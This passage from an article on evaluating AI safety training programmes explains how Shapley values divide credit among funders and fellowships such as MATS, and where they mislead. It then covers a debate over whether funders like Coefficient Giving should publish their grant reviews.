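The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, including the empty group. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before i, and the second is what i adds to S.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties. The shares add up to the total, participants who make the same difference to every group get the same share, a participant who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares from two separate projects can be added together. The first property would help prevent double counting in AI safety. If MATS, the fund that paid for Marius Hobbhahn's early research and Apollo's later donors were all necessary for Apollo to exist, each could truthfully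 claim all 19 of Apollo's staff, and a reader who added up their three reports would count 57 people. Shapley values would divide the credit equally, giving each about 6.

Using Shapley values can also prevent overspending. Suppose the funder and the organization must each spend $700,000 to add 10 researchers to the field, and both think a new researcher is worth $100,000. If each counts all 10 researchers as its own effect, worth $1 million, both go ahead and together spend $1.4 million on something worth $1 million. Both would decline if each counted only its Shapley value of 5 researchers, worth $500,000.

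But the same reasoning leads to bad decisions once somebody has committed. If the organization has already spent its $700,000 and cannot get it back, the funder's $700,000 buys 10 researchers, and a funder who declined because its share was only 5 would miss a good opportunity. If instead the organization alone is enough and is already at work, a $400,000 grant looks worthwhile against a Shapley value of $500,000 but would add no researchers. Someone deciding what to fund next needs to know what the grant will change given what others have done or will do, and a fair division of credit does not show this. When nobody has committed, the participants can compare the total cost with the total benefit and decide together, which also requires no division of credit.

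The difference becomes larger when programmes can replace one another. Suppose a funder is essential, but either of two fellowships would be enough to train the 10 researchers. The funder's Shapley value is 6.7 and each fellowship's is 1.7. A single number for a fellowship can't show both that the field would lose no researchers if one fellowship closed and that it would lose all 10 if both did.

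Shapley values also depend on who counts as a participant. If the organization's mentors are equally necessary and someone lists them separately, the funder's share falls from 5 to 3.3, although nothing has changed in the world. The formula also needs a figure for what every possible group of participants would have achieved. Ten participants can form 1,023 groups, and an evaluator can observe the result for only one. Using Shapley values therefore greatly increases the number of counterfactuals an evaluator has to estimate.

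### Private reviews by funders

Coefficient Giving is probably the organization best placed to make such estimates for AI safety, because it sees its grantees' internal data. It has not published its detailed reviews of MATS, and the 2026 audit of training programmes set off a dispute about whether unpublished reviews are good enough.

The MATS staff member who trusted grantmakers' knowledge of the research gave two reasons why that knowledge matters. Nobody can directly observe a fall in the risk of catastrophe, and substitute measures such as the number of people placed in jobs may mislead. Safety researchers also still disagree about whether some well-known techniques have made AI safer or more dangerous.

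Critics replied that other fields have good reason to prefer outside evaluators, and that a grantmaker's job is to pick the best of the grants on offer, which differs from measuring what a past grant caused. One critic cited GiveWell, which recommends charities in global health and relies on specialists to measure whether treatments work. Grantmakers who review past grants are also judging their colleagues' decisions, and perhaps their own.

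The two sides disagreed less than it first appeared. The MATS staff member also said that a capable independent team would be preferable to a review by the funder, and supported the idea of a GiveWell for AI safety. The obstacle was finding people who could do the work, since even grantmakers were struggling to hire. MATS could not easily pay for the team itself, because MATS would be one of the organizations under review.

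Funders can publish their own analyses without waiting for an independent evaluator. One participant in the debate asked Coefficient Giving to release its existing analyses of grants above $10 million. Other donors and applicants could then use them, and outsiders could find mistakes. Another participant worried that grantmakers might write less candidly, or decide differently, if they knew their reasons would be public.

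Hewlett's experience suggests that a published evaluation can still be candid. The foundation published Camber's evaluation, including interviewees' doubts about its three largest grants, and protected the interviewees by leaving out their names. The evaluation was not fully independent, since Hewlett paid for it and the initiative's programme officer had a say in the list of interviewees. But readers can see which sectors the interviewees came from, what Camber asked and where the evidence was thin, and can discount the findings accordingly.

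Evaluations matter more as grants get larger. The auditor noted that Kairos, one of the organizations in the audit, had just raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering an internal project to set clearer standards for how the career programmes it funds track outcomes. Common standards would make the programmes' own reports easier to compare, but outsiders still could not check the reviews behind the largest grants.
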